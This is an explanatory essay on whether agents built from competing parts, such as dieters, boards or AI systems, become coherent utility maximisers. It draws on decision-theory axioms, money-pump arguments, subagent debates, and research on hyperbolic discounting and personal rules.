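# Do agents built from competing subprocesses become coherent goal pursuers?

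## What it means for an agent with competing parts to be coherent

Suppose a dieter who likes ice cream plans in the morning to skip dessert, eats ice cream that evening, and regrets it the next morning. We can describe the dieter as a system of parts with different goals. One part pursues a lower weight, another pursues the taste of ice cream, and what the person does depends on which part prevails. The same description fits a company board whose members disagree, and some AI researchers apply it to systems rewarded in training for several aims at once, such as being helpful and being harmless. Does such a system come to act as though it had a single goal, and if so, how?

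An agent is usually called coherent if it behaves, across choices and over time, as if it were maximising one fixed utility function. Understanding what this requires takes a little decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

### Utility and the four axioms

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever has the higher number. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and who finds a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The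 scale is arbitrary, since 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would represent the same preferences equally well. We therefore can't use two such scales to tell whether one traveller wants Cardiff more than another does, or whether one part of a person wants something more than another part does.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow such numbers. Their theorem rests on four axioms:

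- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, and either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in return for a gain.
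- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if the agent can be seen as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem concerns the pattern of preferences, whatever produces them, so the agent doesn't have to calculate anything.

People often violate independence. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, one option is a gamble on a hundred numbered tickets that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The other option is $2,400 for certain, and many people choose it. When both options stop paying $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100, many of the same people switch to the gamble with the $2,500 prize, although both options changed in the same way. Many of them see nothing wrong with their choices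 even after reflection. So a person can fall short of coherence without any obvious conflict among their parts.

### What a cycle costs

The usual argument for the axioms is that an agent who violates them can be led to lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a job candidate in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank means only slightly less salary, but prefers C to A because the difference in salary is large. The dean offers C in exchange for A and $20, and the candidate accepts. The dean then offers B for C and another $20, and then A for B and another $20, and the candidate accepts both times. The candidate now has the original contract and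 $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle, which decision theorists call a money pump.

A candidate who foresaw the whole series of trades could escape by taking C at the first offer and stopping there, knowing that the last trade would end in paying for A. But Gustafsson has a version that works on people with foresight. The dean announces three offers in advance. The candidate can first pay $20 to keep A for good. If they refuse, they can swap A for B for free, and if they refuse that, they can swap A for C for free. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A less $20. If the candidate prefers A to B by more than $20, they pay, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

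Cycles like this can arise even when each part has consistent preferences. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes a three-person board that decides by majority vote. Alice ranks the options Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob outvote Carol for X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice for Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob for Z over X. If the dean offers this board the same swaps, and the members care enough about each one, two of the three will vote for every $20 payment. The board ends up with the option it started with, and all three members would rather have the $60 back.

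### Gaps in preference, and plans that do not last

An agent follows a dominated strategy when another available way of acting is better by its own preferences. Money pumps are one way this can happen. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that completeness is the one axiom an agent can violate without following a dominated strategy, and that this exception matters.

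An agent's preferences are incomplete when they leave some pairs of options unranked, and a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice. For example, someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, by contrast, will choose whichever pot gains another dollar. A committee whose members each hold a veto can easily have incomplete preferences, refusing to swap the egg for the album or the album for the egg.

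An agent with incomplete preferences can also fall into a money pump, though its preferences never force it to. It may trade the egg for the album, having no preference against doing so, and then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar for the same reason, which leaves it worse off than when it started. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, so an agent that has given up the egg for the album will keep the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards, this policy protects it from every pump of this sort and never makes it act against a preference. The agent then avoids dominated strategies without having a single utility function. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to model behaviour. Much of the disagreement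 is about what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because the agent always has to choose something. But completeness can fail if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, since the agent may not have one.

The dieter instead lacks time consistency, which means carrying out later the plan one prefers now, provided one has learned nothing new in between. The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens on his way home. He would most like to hear them unbound and then sail on to Ithaca. His second choice is to reach Ithaca after the humiliation of being tied to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island forever. He also predicts that he will want to stay once he hears the song. If he is naive, he ignores this prediction, sails unbound and never gets home. If he is sophisticated, he plans around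 his later change of heart and orders the crew to tie him up, which is wise but gets him only his second choice. Ulysses may satisfy all four axioms at each moment, but he is inconsistent over time because his preferences at sea and near the island do not belong to one fixed utility function. The psychiatrist George Ainslie attributes reversals like the dieter's to a population of interests within the person, each of which has developed around one kind of reward over one range of delay.

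Some philosophers defend resolute choice, which means sticking to the plan that seemed best at the outset. They mostly have in mind agents who violate the independence axiom, rather than agents whose tastes change along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article objects that it is hard to say what it would mean for an agent to choose against its own present preference. If the agent cares about keeping its commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes. Similarly, it is unclear how the dieter's resolution could have any effect unless it changes what the dieter wants when the tub is open.

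### Three things "becomes coherent" can mean

The claim that competing parts become coherent may mean only that the system's behaviour fits one utility function. It may instead mean that the parts merge into one mechanism and no longer have goals of their own, or that they keep their different goals but act by a settled procedure, such as a vote, an order of precedence or a contract.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Bales's board has a fully settled procedure, but its choices are cyclic. Merging the parts does not guarantee consistent behaviour either, since a single person can have cyclic preferences without having rival parts. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar in both cases. The same drinker can taste the difference between one lump and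 three, and prefers three. Finally, a board whose chair has a steady ranking and decides everything will look from outside like one maximiser, but the other members still have their own preferences, which will affect the board's choices if the chair falls ill.

The claim about behaviour can be too easy to satisfy, because any behaviour maximises something if there is enough freedom in describing outcomes. Bales imagines a trader who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Each trade is an improvement if the trader values a banana at the second moment, a carrot at the third and an apple at the fourth, even though the trades look like a cycle. Katja Grace makes a similar point in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with a traveller who pays to fly out and pays again to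 fly home. The traveller ends up back at the starting point with less money, but does not mind because they wanted to take the trip.

Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only where it would be rational to care about the difference. Experimenters need a more workable standard. They learn little from finding that a utility function fits an agent's choices unless they decide beforehand how to describe the outcomes and then use the function to predict choices other than those it was estimated from.

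### Subagents, tools and a dispute about minds

A module is a specialised part of a system, which may or may not have a goal of its own. A subagent is a part that one can usefully describe as having its own goal and acting to further it. Protein-folding software is a tool for the biologist who runs it, because it has no preference about which protein it folds. The dieter's memory of what is in the freezer is also a tool, since it is as useful for finding the ice cream as for throwing it away. A sign of a subagent is that it keeps pursuing the same result and finds another route when something blocks the obvious one. The distinction matters because a system with one goal-directed part and a hundred tools does not have to settle a conflict between goals before it plans, though it may still plan badly.

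In *Hierarchical Agency*, a post written as a conversation with the language model Claude, Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. Kulveit's working test, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, counts a collective as an agent if crediting it with beliefs and desires helps predict what it does. Kulveit is interested in systems where this works for both the whole and its parts. He also wants the theory to describe both levels with the same kind of mathematical object, which rules out a model where agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract is not an agent.

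In the comments under the post, Kulveit expected the first artificial general intelligence to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is. A commenter replied that several agents make a very poor model of a human mind, and that the idea appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. The commenter argued that a mind's components have different capabilities and tendencies but little resemblance to agents, and that calling them agents is not useful.

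Kulveit's reply to the same commenter addressed the related assumption that whatever is at the top of such a hierarchy must be in charge. Kulveit wrote that an agent's level is independent of its power, and gave the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency as a whole but much less than its members. The composite picture therefore does not require a strong ruler, or even a strong whole. It does require the parts to be agents in some useful sense, and the objection still applies there. A mind might be one process with inconsistent preferences, and "the part that wants ice cream" a convenient label for some of them. The two accounts usually predict the same behavior. They differ when one part does something that inconsistency alone would not predict, such as bargaining with another part or arranging matters in advance to defeat it. Whether "subagent" is the right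 word depends on evidence of this kind in each case.

### Whether exploitation makes capable AI coherent

According to a well-known argument, capable AI will become coherent whatever it consists of, so this internal detail matters little in the long run. Steve Omohundro gave early versions in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea, notably in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Omohundro's example, which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats, is a person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis. According to the argument, a capable system will not waste its resources like that, so it will act as if maximising expected utility.

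Bales reconstructs the argument from three premises and rejects each one. The argument requires a money pump for every axiom, but there is none for continuity. The closest case is an agent so averse to some outcome that it pays a penny to avoid any risk of it, whether the risk is 10%, 1% or one in a billion. That may be odd, but the agent gets something for its penny and suffers no guaranteed loss. Thornley objects more broadly that the theorems people cite for the argument do not state that agents who fail to maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies.

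The argument also depends on capable AI being free of such weaknesses. There is some reason to expect this, since developers, competition between products and AI systems that help to build other AI systems all push towards competence. But boards still vote by majority in highly competitive markets, and democracies still change governments, and therefore preferences, during international rivalries. Presumably they are seldom exploited, or these arrangements have benefits that outweigh the exploitation. To exploit a preference cycle, someone has to know about it, want to profit from it and control the goods in question. A swindler who can do all that can usually just lie, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against lies. Consistency also takes effort that could go into, say, understanding the stock market, and exact maximisation over a detailed picture of the world is computationally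 infeasible.

Bales argues that removing a cycle has another drawback, because the agent has to drop one of the preferences in it. If an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A builds a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will use resources to trade C for A, which its maker thinks is a mistake. The same problem arises for the board. Any consistent ranking of X, Y and Z overrules a majority on at least one pair, so two of the three members have a reason to keep the cycle, at least on that pair.

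The remaining premise is that knowing an AI system maximises expected utility would help predict what it does. As the apple trader illustrates, this fails unless we can say something about which utility functions are likely. Bales still accepts the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation probably pushes capable systems closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet and where someone is likely to take advantage of them. This seems right, but it only gives the direction of the push. How far the push goes depends on how often the losses occur and the resources needed to prevent them.

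It also leaves open what happens inside the agent. A board that wants to stop losing $60 could let one member decide, agree on a ranking in advance, or dismiss two members, and the dean would notice no difference. The literature offers several possible mechanisms for coherence. Under a personal rule, the dieter commits to making the same choice in every similar case, so eating ice cream tonight sets a precedent for every later evening. Under aggregation, the whole system maximises a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. Under a contract, the parts trade concessions and bind themselves to the terms, even if one of them later wants to withdraw. In a coalition, some of the parts act together while keeping their own goals. Under dominance, one part decides for the whole, which Kulveit calls an "internal dictatorship" when describing people who suppress many of their own motives.

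## Hyperbolic discounting and the self as a population of interests

*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) traces changes of mind like the dieter's to discounting, the fall in a reward's present value as its delay grows. All discounting makes people impatient to some degree, but whether it also makes them change their minds depends on the shape of the discount curve.

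### Two discount curves

Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its remaining value with each unit of delay:

V = A × δ^D

Here V is the present value, A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay, and δ is the fraction of value left after one unit of delay. If δ is 0.5 per day, a reward of 100 is worth 50 a day in advance and 25 two days in advance.

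Psychologists more often use a hyperbolic formula that James Mazur published in 1987:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The constant k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, a reward is worth half its full value one day in advance, a third at two days and a quarter at three. The first day of delay removes half the value, but the fourth removes only a fifth of what is left.

Suppose someone with this k can have 60 on one day or 100 the day after. The table gives the present value of each reward as the earlier one approaches.

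| Time until the smaller reward | Value of the 60 | Value of the 100, a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 20 | 25 |
| 1 day | 30 | 33.3 |
| Half a day | 40 | 40 |
| None | 60 | 50 |

The person plans to wait for the 100, then switches half a day before the 60 is due. With exponential discounting at δ = 0.5, the smaller reward would be worth 60 and the larger 50 on the day the smaller one is due, and 30 and 25 the day before. The ratio never changes, because it depends only on the time between the two rewards. The economist Robert Strotz pointed out in 1956 that any non-exponential discount curve makes preferences inconsistent over time.

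The curves also differ at long delays. Ainslie compares them for a reward worth 10 immediately, setting δ and k so that its value on both curves is 1 at a delay of 10 time units. At a delay of 40 units, the exponential value has fallen to 0.001, but the hyperbolic value is still 0.27. So the hyperbolic discounter is tempted when a small reward is close, but cares enough about large distant rewards to take precautions beforehand.

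Hyperbolic discounting does not always mean inconsistency. If a reward might disappear at some constant rate that the person does not know, they can average over the possible rates, giving less weight to high ones, and get exactly 1/(1 + kD). (Averaging several exponential discounters works the same way, which matters for systems that add up their parts' goals.) But this person learns from waiting. If both rewards are still available after a day, high rates of loss look less likely, and k falls from 1 to 1/2. The 100 is then worth 66.7 and the person still waits for it, so uncertainty about the rate of loss is not enough to cause a real reversal.

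### Pigeons and rats

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested six hungry pigeons over 11 months. Pecking a green key gave a bird 2 seconds of access to food, and pecking a white key gave it 4 seconds of access but made it wait 4 seconds longer. Every trial lasted 60 seconds, so choosing the quicker meal did not bring the next one any sooner.

All six birds preferred the smaller meal when it came almost at once. When the experimenters added the same delay, up to 12 seconds, to both meals, all six switched to the larger one. After they removed the added delay, four birds switched back, but two kept choosing the larger meal on every trial. Those two had gone through the delays in different orders, so order alone does not explain why they persisted. The experiment is good evidence that preferences reverse, though they evidently depend on past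 experience as well as current delays.

Green, Fisher and colleagues (1981), in *Preference reversal and self control*, found the same pattern with a larger difference between the meals. Their pigeons chose between 2 seconds of grain after a 2-second delay and 6 seconds of grain after a 6-second delay, and took the smaller meal on nearly every trial. With 18 seconds added to both delays, they took the larger meal on more than 80% of trials.

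If preferences reverse predictably, an animal might learn to prevent the reversal. In *Picoeconomics*, Ainslie (1992) describes his 1974 experiment testing this in pigeons. The pigeons almost always took a small immediate meal over a larger one a few seconds later. He then gave them a chance to make the small meal unavailable by pecking several seconds before the choice, and some of the birds came to peck regularly. They did not peck when it had no effect, or when they needed to peck to get the small meal, so they were not pecking out of habit or excitement. They also did not peck when the opportunity came only just before the choice. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this result too, because by then the small meal is already worth more to them.

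Marvin Deluty and colleagues obtained a similar result with electric shocks in 1983. Their rats tended to choose a large delayed shock over a smaller immediate one. But when they could commit in advance, they often pressed a bar that guaranteed the smaller, earlier shock, and they did so more often when that shock was further in the future.

Later experiments conflict on whether rats discount future shocks. *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting* reports that rats chose a punished reward more often as the delay before the punishment increased, as discounting predicts. In *Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats*, Zech, Schäble and Kalenscher (2022) gave rats food 21 seconds after they entered either arm of a maze, with a shock after 1 second in one arm and after 20 seconds in the other. The rats chose the early shock about 55% of the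 time, although discounting would have favoured the late one. The researchers suggest that a shock spoils food that arrives soon after it. Alternatively, animals may dread waiting for a shock, but dread alone can't explain Deluty's reversal, because it would favour the smaller, earlier shock at every distance. The food experiments are firmer evidence than the shock experiments.

### People choosing money

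Whether people show the pattern depends on the reward and the timescale. Ainslie notes that volunteers did not show it when experimenters paid them small sums during a single session, which makes sense because they could not spend the money until they left. People did show it when the reward was relief from a loud noise, or when the delays for money were weeks, months or years.

In a 1983 survey by Ainslie and Haendel, many people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Both choices offer another $50 for waiting two more years, and neither includes an immediate payment.

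Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994), in *Temporal Discounting and Preference Reversals in Choice Between Delayed Outcomes*, worked out the delays at which people switched between $20 and $50, between $100 and $250, and between $500 and $1,250. This is a demanding test because the exponential and hyperbolic formulas predict different switching points. In each pair the larger sum is 2.5 times the smaller. If the smaller payment is delayed by another month, keeping someone indifferent between the two requires delaying the larger payment by one more month under exponential discounting, but by two and a half months under hyperbolic discounting. Both formulas predict a straight line when one delay is plotted against the other.

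Straight lines fitted the results well overall, but most individuals' data curved in a way that neither formula allows. People also discounted large sums less steeply than small ones, so a single k does not describe even one person's choices about money. The simple hyperbola gets the direction of the reversals right but is only an approximation, so researchers often call the measured curves "hyperbola-like".

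### From reversals to interests

Ainslie uses the word "interest" for the processes that grow up around one kind of reward over one range of delay. He took the word from economics, where "the coal interest" means everyone who gains from coal. The dieter's ice cream interest might include a habit of walking past the freezer, a vivid memory of the taste and a supply of excuses, which belong together because they have all led to ice cream.

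A person who likes both chocolate and vanilla has two competing desires, but there is little reason to call them opposed interests. The shop serves both flavours at the same time, so their values rise together, and the person will prefer the same flavour at the counter as they did from a distance. If they prefer chocolate, that desire outweighs the desire for vanilla throughout, so they never have a reason to stop themselves from ordering chocolate later.

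The diet and the ice cream are separate interests because the dieter prefers each at a different time. In the morning, the dieter can expect to give in later, so they have a reason to throw the tub away. If throwing it away works, they will be more likely to do it again. In the evening, they want the ice cream and will be drawn to whatever gets around the morning's plan, such as deciding that the diet starts tomorrow. The processes that lead to each reward persist partly by obstructing the processes that lead to the other.

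This is why the outcome depends on strategy as well as strength, and a weak preference can win if the person acts on it early enough. In the table above, the larger reward loses by 60 to 50 at the moment of choice. Two days earlier it is ahead by 25 to 20, so the person would give up as much as 5 units of present value to secure it. A century ago, the economist Alfred Marshall noticed people making a similar trade. Those who could not leave alcohol alone at home bought it a little at a time, in effect paying the shopkeeper a high price to store the rest.

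Ainslie describes several other ways to act early. A person can leave money with a friend, who will give it away if the person overeats. They can keep their attention off the temptation, as young children did in Walter Mischel's experiments when they had to wait 15 minutes for a preferred snack. They can also stop an emotion before it builds up, or encourage a contrary one. All of these methods have drawbacks. Someone who looks away from a temptation can miss useful information, and someone who habitually suppresses sexual feelings to avoid temptation may lose some capacity for sexual enjoyment.

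More than two interests can be involved. Ainslie imagines a miserly person who would like to be generous and also has an urge to gamble that sometimes overcomes the miserliness. This person may be unwilling to give money away or to gamble it for its own sake, but may happily lose it at a church lottery. There, the long-range wish to be generous and the shortest-range urge to gamble together overcome the miserliness, whose range lies between theirs.

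Commitment shows that preferences conflict across time, but it does not by itself show that separate subagents hold them. A pigeon can peck to remove the smaller meal without a plan or a representative of its future self. A single process that values meals hyperbolically is enough, because the larger meal is worth more at the time of the early peck. The case for subagents is stronger when new tactics replace failed ones, as when a drinker who has stopped keeping alcohol at home starts to avoid the shop, then asks a friend for help. Even then, "interest" describes learned processes that compete for control of one body, and some of them may be too simple to count as agents.

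### The present-bias alternative

Many economists prefer a model that David Laibson introduced in the 1990s, borrowing a formula from work on how generations provide for one another. It is known as the beta-delta or quasi-hyperbolic model. An immediate reward has its full value, and a delayed reward is worth

V = A × β × δ^D

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting is exponential except for one extra penalty on everything that is not immediate. If β is 0.5 and δ is so close to 1 that a few days make no difference, 60 now beats 100 tomorrow by 60 to 50. A day earlier both rewards are delayed, and the 100 wins by 50 to 30. The model is easier to use in economic calculations than the hyperbola, and *It will be worth it, in the end* shows the two making the same prediction about this kind of reversal.

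Hyperbolic discounting and the beta-delta formula give different predictions when neither reward is immediate. In the choice between $50 in one year and $100 in three, β multiplies both values and cancels out, as it does for $50 in four years and $100 in six. Both pairs are two years apart, so a person who follows the beta-delta formula would choose the same way each time. Many of Ainslie and Haendel's respondents did not. In *Temporal discounting when the choice is between two delayed rewards*, Green, Myerson and Macaux also found that discounting between two delayed payments was hyperbola-like, and that it became less steep as the sooner payment moved further away.

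Supporters of the model can answer with a 2007 version by Samuel McClure and colleagues, which replaced the sudden penalty with a second exponential curve, so that value is a weighted sum of a steep curve and a shallow one. The steep part fades gradually, which allows reversals even when the sooner reward is some way off. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, a quasi-hyperbolic model of this kind, with separate short-term and long-term components, explained both how long individual rats stayed at a dwindling food source and how they chose between immediate and delayed rewards. Earlier attempts to explain both behaviours with one set of time preferences had failed. Ainslie replies that adding parameters naturally improves a model's fit, so a good fit to discounting data no longer favours either side.

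Ainslie also objects to the usual explanation for the extra pull of immediate rewards, that they arouse an appetite or emotion. People procrastinate over dull tasks, buy houses against their better judgement and fail to save for retirement, and no state of arousal lasts long enough to explain all of that. His other objection is that the model assumes adults' long-term patience, which needs explaining because babies already discount steeply at four months old. He thinks people learn patience by choosing between whole series of rewards, which the hyperbola's high values at long delays make possible.

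However, arousal clearly matters in some cases. In 1981, Grosch and Neuringer trained pigeons to wait 15 seconds for a preferred grain, and the pigeons waited on about 80% of trials. When both foods were visible behind a transparent barrier, the birds waited on only about 15%. The delay was the same in both conditions, so no formula based on delay alone can explain the difference. Ainslie accepts that sudden appetites are a problem for the pure hyperbola too, and suggests that expecting to give in increases the appetite, which in turn makes giving in more likely.

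The original beta-delta formula therefore looks inadequate as a full account of reversals, but the two-curve version remains a serious alternative to the hyperbola. Both accounts would give the dieter conflicting interests, but they differ in how many to expect. The beta-delta model fits naturally with a division into two parts, which Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin had already proposed in 1981 as a farsighted "planner" and a shortsighted "doer". With a hyperbola, a reversal can happen over seconds, days or years, and a person can have an interest for each range, like the miser at the church lottery, who has at least three.

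### Whether the brain has two valuing systems

If the planner and the doer were separate brain systems, the idea of competing parts would have a physical basis. In 2004, McClure and colleagues reported evidence from brain scans for such a separation. Regions that humans share with other animals responded mainly when a reward was imminent, while regions of the prefrontal cortex responded to rewards at any delay. The researchers concluded that one system values immediate rewards and another values rewards in general.

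Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged the two-system account in 2007. They found that activity in some of the same supposedly impulsive regions fell as a reward was delayed, in much the same way as the value implied by each person's choices. This offers a simpler explanation of the earlier result, because a single system that tracks value would respond more strongly to imminent rewards, which people usually value more. Researchers can separate the theories by comparing brain responses to an immediate reward and a delayed one that the same person values equally. These responses should differ only under the two-system account.

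Later work complicates the single-system account without establishing two systems. *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula* links reversals to early activity in the insula, a region deep in the folds of the cortex, and to sustained extra processing of immediate rewards in the visual cortex. So the brain may handle an immediate reward differently from the start. But the extra visual processing could raise the value that a single system assigns to the reward, much as the sight of grain made the pigeons less patient. On this evidence, Kable and Glimcher's single system is the simpler explanation, and a person can have rival interests without a separate brain system for each.

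Even if there were two systems, they would have to control the same body. If one favoured the diet and the other the ice cream, the brain would still need some way to weigh one against the other before the dieter could decide whether to open the freezer.

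## How personal rules steady preference by grouping choices

A dieter who would eat dessert when deciding only for tonight may skip it when deciding for every evening of the month. Ainslie (2018), in *The Picoeconomics of Addiction*, calls this bundling, or choosing between series of rewards instead of one pair at a time. Anyone who follows a personal rule, such as "no dessert on weekdays", bundles choices in this way.

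### The arithmetic of a series

The hyperbolic discounter from the earlier example, with k = 1 per day, takes 60 now over 100 a day later because the delayed 100 is worth only 50 now. Suppose the same choice comes up every two days, and the person has to make a single decision for five occasions. The smaller rewards arrive on days 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the larger ones on days 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Pair | Value now of the 60 | Value now of the 100 | Running total, smaller rewards | Running total, larger rewards |
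|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 80 | 75 |
| 3 | 12 | 16.7 | 92 | 91.7 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 12.5 | 100.6 | 104.2 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 10 | 107.2 | 114.2 |

The smaller reward is worth more only in the first pair. In every later pair, both rewards are far enough away that the larger one is worth more. The totals are almost equal after three pairs, and after five the larger rewards total about 114 and the smaller ones about 107. The person is as impatient as before, since k is still 1.

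Bundling choices doesn't change an exponential discounter's preference. If a reward keeps 0.55 of its value for each day of delay, 100 tomorrow is worth 55 today, which is less than 60 now. In the next pair, two days later, the 60 is worth 18.15 today and the 100 is worth 16.64. The added delay reduces both values in each later pair by the same factor, so the totals stay in the ratio 60 to 55 however many pairs the person adds.

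The beta-delta formula does predict that bundling shifts preference toward the larger reward. With β at 0.5, as before, the smaller reward is worth more in the first pair (60 against 50) but less in the second (30 against 50), so the larger rewards are worth more in total (100 against 90). Evidence that bundling works therefore counts against exponential discounting, but it does not help decide between the hyperbolic and beta-delta formulas.

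### Reading today's choice as a prediction

Usually nobody makes the dieter decide for the whole month. They can eat ice cream tonight and still intend to start tomorrow. According to Ainslie, people bundle their choices without any outside constraint once they notice that the present choice predicts later ones. If the dieter gives in on an ordinary evening, they have reason to expect to give in on other ordinary evenings, and so to expect less benefit from the diet. One chocolate éclair has no noticeable effect on weight, but it makes the dieter less confident that they will keep to the diet. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction, because each estimate of future self-control influences the present choice, and that choice is then evidence for the next estimate.

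The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and Temptation* (1999), gives the example of a pianist who plays at a club every night and has dinner beforehand with a friend who loves good wine. The pianist loves it too, but plays worse after drinking. In the morning the pianist would rather play well, and at dinner would rather have the wine. If there were only one performance, the wine would win. But tomorrow there will be the same friend and another good bottle, and a pianist who drinks tonight has little ground for expecting to refuse then. On Ainslie's account, the pianist ends up comparing a long run of good performances with a long run of pleasant dinners, and the performances win. (Bratman himself doubts that a prediction of this kind gives the pianist a reason to refuse.)

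According to Ainslie's *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (2005), conventional theories attribute self-control to a governing faculty, such as the ego, that values the future consistently. Bundling choices under a personal rule requires no such faculty. The pianist at dinner likes wine as much as ever and refuses it only because more now seems to depend on this one choice.

The prediction has to be quite strong, though. On day 0, the best plan in the table is to take the 60 today and the 100 on each of the four later occasions, which is worth about 124. Scott-Kakures (2002), in a review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, describes the same temptation in the novelist John Cheever, whose journals record that he reached for the whiskey every noon and woke up guilty every night. Even at noon, Cheever probably preferred a future of sober days to one of drunken days, but he most wanted a drink now and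 the sober days afterwards.

A rule works only if the person thinks this combination is unlikely. Suppose that waiting today makes them certain to wait on the four later occasions. If they take the 60 today, they will wait on all four with probability p and otherwise give in on all four. The four later rewards are worth about 64 now if they are the larger ones and 47 if they are the smaller ones, so giving in today is worth about 107 + 17p. That is less than the 114 from waiting every time only if p is below 0.41, so a lapse today has to reduce the chance of later restraint by at least 59 percentage points. With ten occasions instead of five, a reduction of 35 points is enough, because more later rewards depend on today's choice. Rules should therefore work best for choices that recur often and closely resemble one another.

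### Experiments that impose the bundle

The simplest question to test is whether animals and people add up the values of a series of rewards. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested eight rats with two levers. One gave sugar solution at once, in amounts that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres, and the other gave 150 microlitres after three seconds. Each press brought one reward in half of the sessions and three rewards, six seconds apart, in the other half, each with the delay the rat had chosen.

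The rats chose the larger, delayed reward more often when the rewards came in threes. The difference was significant in both halves of the experiment (p < 0.001 and p = 0.03). It appeared when the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, amounts at which the rats did not overwhelmingly favour either lever. Fullness probably doesn't explain the difference, because the rats' choices earned them about as many rewards per session in both conditions (56 and 54). Rats presumably have no beliefs about their own character, so the result also suggests that adding up a series of rewards does not depend on self-prediction.

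In human experiments, a bundle of three payments usually contains three times as much money as a single payment, and larger sums make people more patient even without bundling. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, avoided this problem by keeping the totals fixed. They asked 252 American adults to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, and either left each sum whole or divided it into three or nine instalments. They found the delay at which each person liked both options equally. After they excluded 30 people who failed attention checks, the average delay was 266 days for single payments, 443 days for three instalments and 715 days for nine. Bundle size accounted for about 10% of the variation within people's answers.

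Stein and Madden also used each person's answer about single payments to predict their answers about instalments, by adding up hyperbolic values as in the table. The predictions were very good for the group, about 10% out on average, but poor for individuals. One standard deviation of the error was a factor of seven for three instalments and a factor of nine for nine instalments, so someone predicted to wait a year might easily have waited two months or seven years.

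Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, repeated the test with 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. Half chose between hypothetical gains and half between hypothetical losses. Bundling made the smokers give more weight to later outcomes, especially losses. Overall, it accounted for about 3.5% of the variation, less than in the earlier study. Bundles of nine worked no better than bundles of three, which conflicts with both the earlier result and the formula. The researchers suggest that their measure was too coarse to detect the difference. Another sign of a problem with the measure was that smokers valued a delayed $900 at more than $540, when their answers to a previous task implied a value of $450.

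### Experiments that leave people free to choose

In all these studies, the experimenter or the apparatus bundled the choices. Testing Ainslie's account of willpower requires people who could choose differently each time but still treat their choices as connected.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tried this in *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-Control* (2001). Their students faced five weekly choices between a smaller reward at once and a larger one a week later, with money in one experiment and pizza in another. One group had to choose for all five weeks together, while a second expected to choose afresh each week. A third group expected the same as the second, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". Choosing for all five weeks together increased preference for the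 larger reward, more so for pizza than for money. The suggestion alone had a smaller effect, which Stein and Madden report was statistically significant for pizza but fell short for money.

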